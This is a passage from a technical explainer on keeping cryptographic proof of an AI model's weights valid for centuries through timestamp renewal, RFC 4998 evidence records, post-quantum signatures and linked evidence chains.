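| From T₁ to T₂ | Second preimages, and collisions in the authority's tokens | An outsider can replace the weights, or get backdated tokens |
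| After T₂ | Nothing | – |

### What cryptographers have proved

The induction assumes that each algorithm is perfectly secure until it fails. Real schemes always leave an attacker a tiny chance of success, and attackers of an archive have centuries to keep trying. Ordinary security proofs limit the total number of steps an attacker can take, so they offer little assurance for a system that runs indefinitely.

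In *Modeling Computational Security in Long-Lived Systems*, Canetti, Cheung and colleagues limited the attacker's speed and memory but not its total running time. They modelled a timestamping system with a series of signature services. Each service signs for one period and remains available for checking during the next two, so at most three run at once. They proved that, with high probability, new services work correctly for a long but limited time, whatever an attacker forged before those services started. The proof assumes that nobody can feasibly forge a service's signatures while it is running.

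This is weaker than a guarantee for any particular model. Canetti and colleagues point out that in every period an attacker has a small chance of guessing a valid certificate, and these chances add up. An attacker who succeeds once can have the forgery renewed forever, just like a genuine file. With sound algorithms, the risk is negligible even over 500 years. But suppose there is a 1% chance in each decade that someone secretly breaks the current scheme before the archive renews. The chance of at least one such failure over the 50 decades to 2526 is then about 40%.

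*On the Security of Long-lived Archiving Systems*, by Geihs, Demirel and Buchmann, adds hash functions to the model of Canetti and colleagues and extends the proof to evidence records. It represents each hash function as a random oracle, an idealised function that gives every new input a random output. When a hash function fails in this model, it stops returning outputs. A real hash function keeps producing digests after someone has secretly learned to find collisions, so the proof doesn't cover the dishonest trainer.

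Geihs and colleagues mention two other gaps. Their proof treats the archive as a trusted notary that checks the previous timestamp and vouches for it, whereas a real verifier checks the whole chain. They also assume that the attacker's computing power stays constant, although real computers get faster.

A proof without the notary must also account for someone who submits a digest in 2026 before having a file, hoping to build one later that fits. Collision resistance alone is not known to rule this out in general, so the proof may need a stronger property called preimage awareness, which means that anyone who produces a digest must already know an input for it. In 2006, John Kelsey and Tadayoshi Kohno showed how an attacker could use many collisions to commit to a digest first and choose most of the file afterwards. For SHA-256, this attack would take around 2¹²⁸ steps even if finding collisions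 took no work, so a trainer would find it much easier to prepare two finished models with the same digest.

*Post-Quantum-Resilient Audit Evidence for Long-Lived Regulated Systems* (Kao, 2025) covers quantum attacks on signed records of what AI systems did in fields such as medicine. Kao proves that an attacker with a quantum computer can't forge a record, make one record fit two events, or produce two conflicting logs with the same final digest. The proofs assume a collision-resistant hash function and a signature scheme that quantum computers can't break. One step also counts a second valid signature on an already signed record as a forgery, which the stated assumption doesn't exclude. This is harmless for an archive, because the record's content stays the same. More importantly, the theorems cover only records whose algorithms are still secure, so they can support a single link in a chain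 of renewed signatures but not the renewals that connect the links.

All these results support renewal, provided the archive renews on time and no trainer had a secret collision attack at the start. An archive cannot use them to predict how long a particular algorithm will last.

### Why the developer can't simply sign again

The developer could instead sign the old manifest again in 2036 with ML-DSA. CENSUS, which sells preservation services, argues against this in *Digitally signed documents in the quantum era* for banks with millions of documents, partly because of the cost. Cost hardly matters for a single model, but the paper's other objection does apply. A new signature is evidence of what the signer vouches for at the time of signing, not of who originally signed the document or when.

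A signature from 2036 shows that someone with the developer's new key approved these weights. If the developer altered the weights in 2035, the new signature would still verify, and the developer could write "first released in December 2026" in the metadata. Kao lists two conditions for re-signing old records: the re-signing must be done honestly, and nobody can have changed the log beforehand. A verifier in 2076 cannot check either condition from the new signature.

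| | New timestamp over the old signature | New signature by the developer |
|---|---|---|
| What it shows | The weights and the old signature existed by 2036 | The developer vouches for the weights under its new key |
| Whom the verifier has to trust | The timestamping authority | The developer, and whoever kept its copy of the weights |
| Who can request or make it | Anyone with the files | Only the developer |
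| Does it preserve evidence that the developer signed in 2026? | Yes, if T₁ is sound | No |

The difference between re-signing and timestamping would matter most in a dispute. A developer whose model caused harm in 2030 has no reason to sign it again and might prefer to sign a safer version and call it the original. The victims can have the old signature timestamped without the developer's permission, so the developer can't later dismiss it as a forgery from the 2040s.

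Re-signing is still useful when the original signature is weak from the start, as a P-256 signature from December 2026 may be. A timestamp would prove only the signature's age, and the signature itself might be forged. The developer still has the original weights and can sign them with SLH-DSA now, but the new signature needs its own timestamp.

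## How does an evidence record work when the data is a large model?

In the example's chain of timestamps, each new token covers the weights, the signature and all earlier tokens, so the archive has to read 2 TB at each renewal. With an evidence record, the standard format for such chains, some renewals require almost no reading. Gondrom and colleagues specified the format in RFC 4998, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, for archives with large numbers of signed documents. It suits models less well, because each model consists of a few enormous files and the developer's signature covers only a list of their digests.

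### From 106 files to one timestamp

The archive first decides which files belong together. RFC 4998's term for such a set is a data object group, and its example is a document with its signature. For the example model, the group should contain the 100 weight files, the small files (say five) and the bundle with the manifest, signature and certificate, or 106 files in all. The archive then:

1. hashes each file with SHA-256;
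2. sorts the 106 digests in ascending order, joins them end to end and hashes the result, which gives one digest for the group;
3. does the same for every other model or document in the batch;
4. combines the group digests in pairs, sorting each pair before hashing it, and repeats this until only the root of the hash tree is left;
5. sends the root to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed token.

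Because the digests are sorted, a verifier can rebuild the tree without knowing which digest was on the left. But sorting also discards the order of the files, and the tree doesn't include their names, so swapping the names of two weight files would leave the group digest unchanged. The manifest pairs each path with a digest, so a verifier who checks it would notice the swap.

One token is enough for the whole batch. If the archive later deletes one of the models, the evidence for the others is unaffected.

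### What the archive keeps for each model

A verifier can check one model without the whole tree, because the archive reduces it to a series of short lists. The first list holds the digests of the model's own files, and each later list holds the digests the verifier has to add at the next level up.

In an archive of a million objects, a tree with two branches at each node has 20 levels, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The inclusion path from the model's group digest to the root therefore has 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes in total. Doubling the archive adds only 32 bytes. The list of digests for the model's own files is longer, at 106 × 32 = 3,392 bytes. RFC 4998 also allows more than two branches at each node, but this makes the path longer. With 16 branches there are only five levels, but each needs 15 digests, for a total of 2,400 bytes.

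The reduced tree and the token form an archive timestamp. To check it, the verifier hashes a file and looks for the digest in the opening list. The verifier then sorts and hashes that list, adds the result to the next list, and continues up to the root, which must match the digest in the token. Someone with only one of the weight files can do this after hashing 20 GB. Someone with the whole model can also check that the opening list contains the digests of the 106 files and no others, which shows that nobody has added or removed a file.

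A verifier also needs the authority's certificates and revocation records to check the token. Gondrom and colleagues require archives to preserve these, and they recommend storing them inside the token.

### Renewing the token or the whole tree

An archive timestamp can fail because its token or the hash function of its tree becomes unreliable. RFC 4998 has a different procedure for each case.

If the authority's certificate is about to expire or its signature scheme is weakening, the archive uses *timestamp renewal*. It hashes the old token and gets a new token over the result. It doesn't have to read the weights, and it can put a million old tokens into one tree and renew them all with a single new token. The new archive timestamp joins the old one in a chain, and every tree in that chain has to use the same hash function.

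If that hash function is weakening, the archive needs *hash-tree renewal*. It picks a new hash function H and computes, for each data object d(i),

h(i) = H(d(i))

ha(i) = H(atsc(i))

h(i)′ = H(h(i) + ha(i))

atsc(i) is all the earlier evidence for the object, encoded in chronological order, and the plus sign joins two digests end to end. For a group of files, the archive computes a separate h(i)′ for each file, using the same ha(i). These values become the leaves of a new tree, and a token over its root starts a new chain. Each leaf ties a file to its old evidence under the new hash function, so nobody can later attach that evidence to a different file. The full series of chains is called an archive timestamp sequence, and it makes up most of the evidence record.

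The example's three tokens fit this structure as follows:

| Date | Procedure | What the new token covers | Chain | Data to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Initial archive timestamp, T₁ | The 106 files, hashed with SHA-256 | 1 | 2 TB |
| 2036 | Hash-tree renewal, T₂ | The 106 files and chain 1, hashed with SHA3-512 | 2 | 2 TB |
| 2055 | Timestamp renewal, T₃ | T₂, hashed with SHA3-512 | 2 | Some kilobytes |

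In 2055, ML-DSA is ageing but SHA3-512 is still sound, so the archive does not need to retrieve the weights from storage. Renewal still works because T₃ shows that T₂ existed before anyone could forge it, and T₂ identifies the weights by their SHA3-512 digests.

A verifier in 2076 reads the 2 TB once and computes both SHA-256 and SHA3-512 digests. The SHA-256 digests must lead to the root in T₁, and the SHA3-512 digests, combined with the digest of chain 1, must lead to the root in T₂. The verifier then checks that T₃ covers T₂, that each token was valid when the next was issued, and that T₃ is valid now.

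A contradiction in the standard could make this check fail on a genuine model. The formula for h(i)′ joins h(i) and ha(i) in that order, but the notes to a diagram sort them first. Fischer (2023), in *RFC Errata*, reported the contradiction and proposed sorting, as the standard does everywhere else. The report still has the status "Reported", so the correction is not official. For an object with one file, two programs that follow different readings agree about half the time, when h(i) is the smaller digest. For the example model, they agree on every file only if ha(i) is larger than all 106 file digests, which happens for about one model in 107. A verifier whose check fails at this step should try the other order before suspecting tampering.

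### What the XML version changes

*Extensible Markup Language Evidence Record Syntax (XMLERS)* (Jerman Blazic, Saljic and Gondrom, 2011), published as RFC 6283, specifies a second version of the evidence record. It stores the record as XML, a text format with labelled fields, instead of the compact binary encoding of RFC 4998. The two renewal procedures are the same in principle, but some of the rules differ.

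For hash-tree renewal, the archive computes one value for the whole model instead of one for each file:

h(j) = H(h(1) … h(n), hseq)

The inputs are the new digests of the model's n files, plus hseq, which is the digest of the earlier evidence. The standard explicitly requires the archive to sort all of these digests before hashing, so the ambiguity that Fischer found does not arise.

The XML version also protects the certificates and revocation records better. RFC 4998 has an optional field for them, which no timestamp covers. Jerman Blazic and colleagues provide a place for them inside the timestamp element, so the next renewal covers them along with the token. This would help a verifier in 2076, who may have no other source for a revocation list from 2036.

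A stricter rule requires every tree and token in a chain to use the same hash function. This is less convenient for models because, if the timestamping authority moves to a newer function, the archive must start a new chain and reread all the weights, even if the old function is still secure. Under RFC 4998, the record can specify the tree's hash function separately from the token's.

An archive that stores evidence records in XML also needs to preserve the rules for converting them to a standard form. Programs do this conversion before hashing because the same XML content can be written in several ways, for example with its attributes in a different order, and each way gives a different digest. Someone in 2526 could probably guess what the labelled fields mean without documentation, but could not reproduce the digests without the exact conversion rules. The weights are binary files and need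 no conversion.

### Why renewing the manifest alone protects nothing

An archive might easily make the mistake of building its record over only the manifest, its signature and the certificate, leaving out the weight files. The developer signed the manifest, so it looks like the document in RFC 4998's example. These three items take up only a few kilobytes, so if the group excludes the weight files, even hash-tree renewal takes a fraction of a second.

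The trouble starts when SHA-256, the manifest's own hash function, fails. Suppose the archive hashes the manifest again with SHA3-512 in 2036 and renews the token in 2055, both on time, and that by 2070 someone can compute second preimages for SHA-256. The attacker then:

1. alters a weight file to change how the model behaves;
2. adjusts the last bits of some of its parameters until the file has the same SHA-256 digest as the original;
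3. distributes the altered model with the genuine manifest, signature and evidence record.

A verifier in 2076 would find all three tokens valid. The manifest is the one from December 2026, the developer signed it, and every file matches its digest. The evidence proves that the list of SHA-256 digests is 50 years old, but by then different weights can match the same list.

To prevent this, someone has to read the weights and hash them with SHA3-512 while SHA-256 still resists second preimages. Doing it in 2071 would be too late, because the new digests would show only which weights the archive held in 2071. Evidence that involves no signature has the same problem. *MoPS* (2017), a design for long-term storage systems, covers timestamps that consist of a digest printed in a newspaper, and the archive must still hash all the data again before the hash function fails.

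Software offers only partial protection. Bouncy Castle's *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* documents an implementation of RFC 4998 in an open-source cryptography library. Its function for timestamp renewal needs only the authority's response, while its function for hash-tree renewal also requires the data and stops with an error if the record doesn't already include them. That check would catch an attempt to renew the evidence with the wrong weights. But the library cannot detect that a small file stands for 2 TB of other files. If the archive has always supplied only the manifest, the library will renew the evidence over the manifest without an error.

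Once the weights are in the group, the old manifest remains useful even after SHA-256 breaks. The SHA3-512 digests fix the contents of every file, so an attacker can no longer substitute a file chosen to match an old SHA-256 digest. The manifest's SHA-256 digests therefore still show which file belongs under which name.

A developer can postpone the need to reread the weights by listing both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-512 digest for each file in the 2026 manifest. The SHA3-512 digest is h(i) in the formula for hash-tree renewal, so the archive could copy it from the manifest in 2036 instead of computing it from the weights. This works for as long as SHA3-512 is secure. The archive should check the digests once, when it first receives the model, in case the developer computed them incorrectly.

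### How long it takes to read the weights again

Hashing one model takes little time. Reading 2 TB takes about 2.8 hours at 200 MB a second, roughly the speed of a single hard disk, and about 17 minutes at 2 GB a second from fast flash storage. SHA3-512 is slower in software than SHA-256 on processors with built-in SHA-256 instructions, so keeping up with 2 GB a second may take several cores. The archive can give each core a different weight file. Red Hat mentions hashing on graphics processors or across several machines as possible future features of the model-signing software.

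Archives that keep checkpoints, the snapshots of the weights that developers save during training, have much more to read. Suppose an archive holds 5,000 checkpoints of 2 TB each, or 10 petabytes:

| Equipment | Combined speed | Time to read 10 petabytes |
|---|---|---|
| One hard disk's speed | 200 MB a second | 19 months |
| One fast flash system | 2 GB a second | 58 days |
| 100 hard disks in parallel | 20 GB a second | 6 days |

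An archive whose data is spread across hundreds of disks can finish hashing in days if each disk's server hashes its own files. An archive that must pass all its data through one machine needs months, and it has to finish before the hash function breaks. Timestamping adds almost no work, since one hash tree with 13 levels covers all 5,000 checkpoints and needs only one timestamp token.

Offline storage makes the hashing slower and riskier. An LTO-9 tape, a common type for archives, holds 18 TB and takes about 12.5 hours to read at full speed. The 10 petabytes would fill 556 tapes, and ten drives running nonstop would need 29 days to read them. Staff would also have to fetch and load every tape, and could damage or misplace some. If the weights are secret, the archive can hash them on an isolated machine and carry only the digests out. Timestamp renewal requires none of this, because the archive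 can keep the evidence records on an ordinary server and leave the tapes in the vault.

Archives that read their tapes every few years to check for decay could compute a digest with a newer hash function during the same read. By the time the old function weakens, they would already have the new digests and might have timestamped them.

Some preservation services can't rehash the weights, because they never hold them. ENISA (2019), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, distinguishes services that store customers' data, services that keep it only until they have made the evidence, and services that store nothing. ETSI's *Electronic Signatures and Infrastructures (ESI)* (2019), a European standard for such services, allows customers to submit only digests, which suits a developer who doesn't want to upload 2 TB or reveal the weights. Such a service can renew its tokens alone, but for hash-tree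 renewal somebody with a full copy of the weights has to supply new digests. If the developer has closed by 2036 and nobody else supplies them, the evidence lapses when SHA-256 is no longer secure, even though the service has done everything it promised. If a customer hashes the wrong files, the service can't detect the mistake, and a verifier decades later will find that no file matches both the old digests and the new ones.

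Gondrom and colleagues recommend keeping at least two evidence records for the same data, using different hash functions and authorities with different signature schemes, in case an algorithm fails before anyone notices. For a large model, the second record adds little work because the archive can compute both digests in one read of the weights.

### What post-quantum timestamps cost

The standard also recommends that timestamps over signed data be at least as strong as the signatures. A developer who signs the example model with SLH-DSA should therefore look for a timestamping authority that also uses a post-quantum scheme. *A Post-Quantum Evidence Layer for Incremental Migration of Legacy Digital Signature Systems* (Dilly and Martina, 2026) measures the overhead of such timestamps. It considers archives of documents with RSA or elliptic-curve signatures, whose owners cannot replace their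 whole signing system at once.

In this design, the archive checks each signature while the old scheme is still secure. It then makes a package of the document's digest, the signature, the certificates and revocation records, the result of the check and the rules it applied. It hashes the packages into a tree and gets a post-quantum token for the root. A verifier in 2076 would have a dated record that the signature passed its check, and would not have to reconstruct which certificates were valid in 2026. The token cannot correct a faulty check or expose a signature that someone had already forged.

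Dilly and Martina built part of this design into PreserveEU, an open-source evidence-record service. They ran it on a laptop processor and issued 280 tokens with each scheme. Each token covered a tree with a single signed PDF. The evidence records used the XML format and SHA-512.

| Authority's signature scheme | Median time per token | Size of one evidence record |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 29 ms | 10 KiB |
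| ML-DSA-44 | 3 ms | 23 KiB |
| ML-DSA-65 | 6 ms | 30 KiB |
| ML-DSA-87 | 6 ms | 39 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHA2-128f | 147 ms | 94 KiB |
| SLH-DSA-SHAKE-256f | 437 ms | 265 KiB |

The records are several times larger than a single signature, and their sizes suggest that each contains about four signatures encoded as text, one on the token and three on certificates. The "f" versions of SLH-DSA sign faster than the "s" versions but have larger signatures. With SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s, which has 29,792-byte signatures, a record with the same structure would be about 160 KiB.

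Each level of the tree added about 215 bytes to a record. A SHA-512 digest is only 64 bytes long, but the format writes it as text and adds XML labels. In an archive of a million objects, the inclusion path would take about 4.3 kilobytes in this format, compared with 1,280 bytes for the digests alone.

These differences are irrelevant for a 2 TB model, though they might matter for an archive of small documents, since the largest record is bigger than some of the PDFs in the test. Even with the slowest scheme, the median time was under half a second, and the largest record is about a seven-millionth of the size of the model's weights, so a model archive can easily use SLH-DSA.

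Finding a timestamping authority is harder. Dilly and Martina had to issue the tokens themselves because no timestamping service offered the post-quantum schemes in the form they needed. Their issuer had no independent clock, so the figures measure computation and size and don't show that anyone can yet buy a trustworthy post-quantum timestamp. They also tested neither kind of renewal, which matters especially for hash-tree renewal because their package contains the document's digest but not the document. An archive that rehashed only the packages would make the same mistake as one that rehashed only the manifest.

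### The Wathīqa draft

*Post-Quantum Evidence Records with Algorithm Agility (Wathīqa Profile)* (Alhemeiri, 2026) proposes a new kind of evidence record for the move to post-quantum cryptography. It is an Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and not a standard. The current version is dated September 6, 2026 and expires on March 10, 2027. It comes with working software, but Alhemeiri acknowledges that no independent cryptographers have reviewed the security argument.

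A Wathīqa record identifies the data by a content address, which consists of the data's length and the root of a SHA3-256 hash tree over fixed-size pieces. Each renewal adds a link with a new signature over this address, ideally under a different scheme, and a digest of the previous link. The example model might have one link signed with ML-DSA-87 in 2026 and another with SLH-DSA in 2036.

Two pieces of evidence place each link in time. A receipt from a public log shows that the signature existed by a certain date. To show that the signature isn't older than it appears, which an ordinary timestamp can't do, the signer includes a value from NIST's randomness beacon, a service that regularly publishes unpredictable random numbers. However, the beacon signs its values with RSA, so anyone verifying them after RSA is broken will need an independent copy of the beacon's past output. On September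 5, 2026, Alhemeiri's software received beacon values whose signatures matched neither the old certificate nor the new one. The draft tells signers to refuse such values.

Timestamp renewal under RFC 4998 already handles a catastrophic quantum break of the signature algorithm if the archive renews in time, because the new token can come from an authority that uses any scheme. Alhemeiri says RFC 4998 does not address such a break and presents the draft as filling that gap, but what the draft adds is the lower limit on the date and a clear record of which scheme protects each link.

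For a large model, the content address has one clear advantage over a manifest: it is a digest of the weights themselves, so a verifier has to read them. But the address stays the same for the life of the record, and the draft has no procedure for replacing SHA3-256. If that function stops resisting second preimages, someone could find other weights with the same address, and every signature in the chain would be valid for them too. An archive that adopted the format would still need an RFC 4998 record over both the weights and the Wathīqa record to move them to a new hash function.

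## How often must evidence be renewed, and what if a break comes first?

Archivists do not know in advance when their algorithms will break, so they have to choose renewal dates based on certificate expiry dates, official lists of approved algorithms, and news of attacks.

### Certificates and official lists

Certificates usually set the shortest interval. ETSI's *Cryptographic Suites* (2026), the European list of algorithms for signatures, timestamps and archives, assumes that a certificate typically lasts three years. If the authority that issued the example's first timestamp, T₁, has such a certificate, the archive must renew the timestamp by December 2029 rather than wait until 2036, because RFC 4998 requires each timestamp to be valid at the date of the next. After the certificate expires, a verifier could no longer rule out a leaked key.

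Renewing every three years takes little computation, since timestamp renewal doesn't involve reading the weights. Each renewal takes about 160 KiB with SLH-DSA, so 333 renewals over 1,000 years would add about 55 MB to a 2 TB model.

These renewals give no protection against an algorithm break if every token uses the same signature scheme. Suppose the archive gets ML-DSA tokens in 2029, 2032 and 2035, and someone breaks ML-DSA in 2037. A forger could then make all three tokens at once, with any dates. To guard against this, the archive needs a token under a different scheme before 2037, so it has to keep track of algorithms as well as certificates.

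ETSI grades each algorithm as "recommended" or "legacy". Legacy algorithms are acceptable for a short time while users phase them out, and legacy status ends by default in 2034. A timestamp is enough to protect an old signature if the archive gets it while the signature's algorithms are still recommended or legacy, and if the timestamp uses recommended algorithms. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, keeps a similar catalogue and revises it about once a year.

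In the United States, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out NIST's plan for retiring the algorithms that a quantum computer could break. NIST will deprecate (discourage the use of) these algorithms after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). The 2030 date applies to RSA and elliptic curves at every approved key size (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026).

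| Algorithm | ETSI, June 2026 | NIST, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | No new certificates after 2026, and old ones must end by 2028 | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| RSA-3072 | Recommended, no end date | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| ECDSA P-256 | Recommended, no end date | Deprecated after 2030, disallowed after 2035 |
| SHA-256 | Recommended, but archives of over 20 years should use longer digests | – |
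| ML-DSA, SLH-DSA | Recommended, no end date | Approved replacements |

Where the lists give different dates, an archive should follow the earlier one. In the example, T₁ uses RSA, so a renewal in 2036 would be late under NIST's schedule, even though it would come before the hypothetical break in 2040.

ETSI's list also gives inconsistent dates. Its main text lets authorities issue certificates for RSA-2048 keys until the end of 2026, but an annex suggests that verifiers accept RSA-2048 signatures only if they were made before January 1, 2026. Software that used the annex's date would reject a genuine signature made in June 2026. ETSI is preparing an update and acknowledges that the document does not yet cover all the needs of preservation services.

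The annex also gives some idea of how much warning these lists provide. It suggests trusting SHA-1 only for signatures from before August 2012, four and a half years before the first practical attack in February 2017. For RSA keys of about 768 bits, the cutoff would have come too late. Under ETSI's usual method, they would have remained acceptable until late 2010, but researchers published a successful attack in August 2010 and had finished the computation in December 2009.

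An archive can automate part of this work. ETSI publishes its list as data files, and its *Schema for machine-readable cryptographic algorithms, and cipher suites catalogues* (2024) defines a format for such catalogues. Software could compare every evidence record with the list each night and report the ones whose algorithms are close to an end date. That check would not have flagged P-256, which ETSI recommended without an end date six months before Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting it for certificate authorities.

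### NIST reopens its schedule

On December 3, 2026, NIST put its 37-day-old timetable in doubt by saying it was "both prudent and urgent that NIST and the cryptography community re-evaluate projections", citing the rapid progress of AI as an analytic tool. Soghoian (2026) reports in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the projections concern how long quantum-vulnerable encryption will remain adequate, and that NIST promised a more aggressive timetable soon. An archive that had planned a renewal for 2035 based on the October timetable should now plan for an earlier one.

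It may have trouble carrying out that plan. NIST estimates that adopting the new algorithms across existing technology could take 10 to 20 years, so post-quantum timestamping services may remain scarce for years.

### A break has to become known before anyone uses it

All of these schedules share a weak assumption, which is that archives will hear of a break before an attacker can use it. Suppose a scheme becomes forgeable at time b, a warning reaches the archive at time p, and renewal takes a time r. An emergency renewal works only if

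p + r < b

For the example model, r might be a day. For 10 petabytes passing through one machine, it could be months. The condition is easiest to meet when published attacks improve gradually, as they did with SHA-1. If the break is secret, p comes after b, and an archive can't save the evidence by renewing quickly. The evidence is safe only if the archive had already moved to another scheme for some other reason.

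Attacks can stay secret for longer than a ten-year renewal period. IBM researchers knew of differential cryptanalysis, a general method for attacking ciphers, by 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered it in the late 1980s. In 2012, researchers found that the makers of the Flame spyware had forged a Microsoft certificate using an unpublished version of the MD5 collision attack. MD5's weakness had been public for eight years by then, so an archive would have been safe from Flame's makers if it had followed the official lists rather than waiting for evidence of a real forgery.

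The weaknesses announced in December 2026 were also secret at first. Anthropic dates their discovery only to "recent months", and the two companies consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. Without the exact dates, archives can't estimate b. The companies could reduce this problem by timestamping their discovery records now and publishing them once nobody relies on the algorithms.

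### Acting on a warning that names no algorithm

Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less confident than Valsorda that the NSA's advisory points to 256-bit curves, because the agency's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits. He argues that people can know what to do without settling the question. That is even more true for an archive than for a website. Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will take important systems down, but renewing evidence leaves the old evidence in place, and an unnecessary timestamp wastes only some kilobytes.

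The archive can therefore act as if every algorithm it uses were the weak one. For the example model, it would:

1. list every algorithm the evidence depends on, including those in certificates, revocation records and trust anchors;
2. hash the weights again with a function of a different design;
3. get new timestamps under at least two signature schemes that the existing evidence does not use;
4. save the certificates and revocation records that it might not be able to obtain later.

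The NSA's advice for national security systems also starts with an inventory, and Otto reports that the agency tells operators to triage equipment they cannot update. The equivalent for an archive is models on offline tape, which should be rehashed first because they take the longest.

The December weaknesses do not affect SLH-DSA or ML-DSA, so these are the obvious choices for new timestamps. If the archive can't find an authority that offers either, a token signed with 3,072-bit RSA is better than nothing. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to replace algorithms across protocols, software and hardware. An archive gets most of that ability from having accounts with several timestamp authorities and software that accepts new hash functions, and it has to arrange both before the emergency.

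### Two chains that repair each other

An archive that already has a second chain of evidence does not depend on a warning at all. For the example model, the two chains could use these algorithms:

| | Chain A | Chain B |
|---|---|---|
| Hash function for the weights and the tree | SHA-512 | SHA3-512 |
| Authority's signature scheme | SLH-DSA-SHA2-256s | ML-DSA-87 |
| A forger has to defeat | SHA-2, or SLH-DSA's design | SHA-3, or module lattices |

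ETSI instead recommends pairing an older scheme with a post-quantum one. Once quantum computers can forge the older signature, the pair's security depends entirely on the post-quantum one. ETSI's post-quantum options for timestamps are all hash-based, so they exclude ML-DSA. An archive that must follow ETSI's list could use SLH-DSA with SHAKE in chain B, but a flaw in SLH-DSA's design would then affect both chains.

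Let A₁ and B₁ be the tokens from 2026. Suppose someone secretly breaks ML-DSA in 2033. The forger can make a false B₁ but not a matching A₁, so a verifier who requires both will reject the forgery, even if nobody knows which scheme has failed.

In 2036, the archive gets A₂ and B₂, each of which must cover both A₁ and B₁. The archive can do this by adding each chain's evidence record to the other chain's hash tree as one more object. If chain B moves to a sound scheme at this point, this repairs it. If chain A then fails in 2045, B₂ can keep the proof valid through the next period, because it shows that A₁ existed in 2036, when nobody could forge it.

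Without these cross-links, forgers could combine failures that happen centuries apart. A forger who broke chain B in 2033 could start a false record there, let honest authorities renew it, and leave it for an accomplice to use when chain A fails in 2400. With the links, the false record's token from 2036 would have to cover a false A₁, which nobody could make while chain A was still secure.

The archive can also use either chain to repair the other's digests. If SHA-512 stops resisting second preimages before the archive has replaced it, the archive can check its copy of the weights against the SHA3-512 digests in chain B. It can then hash the checked copy with a new function and restart chain A.

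### The odds over a thousand years

Suppose the archive renews every ten years, which makes 100 periods in 1,000 years. In each period, let there be a 1% chance that someone can forge a chain's current evidence before the archive moves to sound algorithms. One chain then survives with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Two linked chains fail only if both fail in the same period. If the failures are independent, the chance of that is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the pair survives with probability

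0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99

Now add a 0.1% chance per period of a common failure that defeats both chains at once:

(0.9999 × 0.999)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

Other assumptions give very different results:

| Arrangement | Chance of surviving 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| One chain | 37% |
| Two chains without cross-links, no common failures | 60% |
| Two linked chains, no common failures | 99% |
| Two linked chains, 0.1% common failure | 90% |
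| Three linked chains, 0.1% common failure | 90% |
| Two linked chains, 1% common failure | 36% |
| Two linked chains, 5% failure for each chain and 0.1% common failure | 70% |

A third chain adds less than one percentage point, because nearly all of the remaining risk comes from failures that affect every chain at once. If such failures are as likely as the failure of a single chain, a second chain adds no protection.

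All the inputs are assumptions. Digital signatures are only about fifty years old, so nobody can measure how often an algorithm fails per decade over a millennium. The calculation also assumes that both chains start every period with sound algorithms. If a break stayed secret for two periods and the archive kept using the broken scheme, the 99% would fall to about 97%. But a failure here means only that someone could have forged the evidence, and most models would probably never attract a forger with a secret attack.

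### Does AI make common failures likelier?

0.1% is probably too low an estimate of the chance of common failure over the next few decades. Schemes with different mathematics used to fail years apart, partly because different specialists attacked them and progress was slow. Even the collision attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 came 13 years apart. In 2026, AI models produced the attack on HAWK, the quantum algorithm for module lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses, all announced within about five months of each other. Two mathematically unrelated schemes can fail in the same decade if attackers become much more capable during it.

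Anthropic and OpenAI found their weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third group could find them too. Their statement acknowledges that other countries have research labs. AI systems that are good at breaking into computers could also steal both timestamping authorities' keys, whatever algorithms the authorities use.

But the same tools help defenders. Hurst welcomes AI-assisted mathematics because it can show which assumptions deserve confidence and which designs need replacing. If AI finds most of the existing weaknesses in the next few decades, the surviving schemes will deserve more trust than any scheme does today. If the chance of a common failure is 5% in each of the first three decades and 0.01% in every later one, two linked chains have about an 84% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and most of the risk falls before 2057. An archive with limited money should therefore spend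 it on frequent renewals under varied schemes during those first three decades.

### What an archive can rescue after a missed renewal

Suppose the archive loses its funding and misses every renewal before quantum computers can forge ECDSA and RSA signatures in 2040. New staff discover the gap in 2043. They should immediately hash everything with a sound function and get a new timestamp. The timestamp limits the possible forgers to people who could forge RSA signatures by 2043, though it does not restore the lost proof. Each year of delay would add to the number of possible forgers.

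What else they can recover depends on what has failed:

| What happened before the renewal | What still holds | Independent evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The authority's certificate expired | Only someone with the key could have made the token | Proof that the key had not leaked, such as late revocation records or a record of its destruction |
| Someone broke the authority's signature scheme | The old digests still fit only the original files | Proof that the token or the digests existed before the break |
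| Someone found collisions in the hash function | Outsiders still cannot replace the weights | A dated digest of the released files under another hash function, in case the trainer prepared two versions |
| Someone learned to compute second preimages | The old digests no longer identify the weights | A copy of the weights, or digests under a sound function, with dated evidence from before the attack |

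In 2043, SHA-256 is still sound and only the signatures are in doubt, so the staff need proof that T₁ existed before 2040. They may find that proof in someone else's records, because T₁ covers the root of a hash tree that may have included a million other objects. Some of those objects' owners may have copied their evidence and renewed it elsewhere. If one of them did so before 2040, that record proves that T₁ is genuine. The archive's inclusion path then connects the example model to the same root.

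Otherwise, the staff can look for the timestamping authority's audit trail, a digest published before 2040, or a copy of the model at another institution. The history of a copy matters more than the number of copies. One that a library catalogued in 2030 and kept offline is better evidence than ten downloaded from the same website in 2042, since a forger could have supplied all ten.

ETSI says that a signature that has already passed a check can also be maintained without adding timestamps, by keeping the rules and all the data used for that check in secure storage. If the archive did this in 2026 and can show that nobody had access to the vault afterwards, it has some evidence for the missing years. This evidence is weaker than a timestamp from an outside authority because a verifier has to trust the archive's staff and its access logs.

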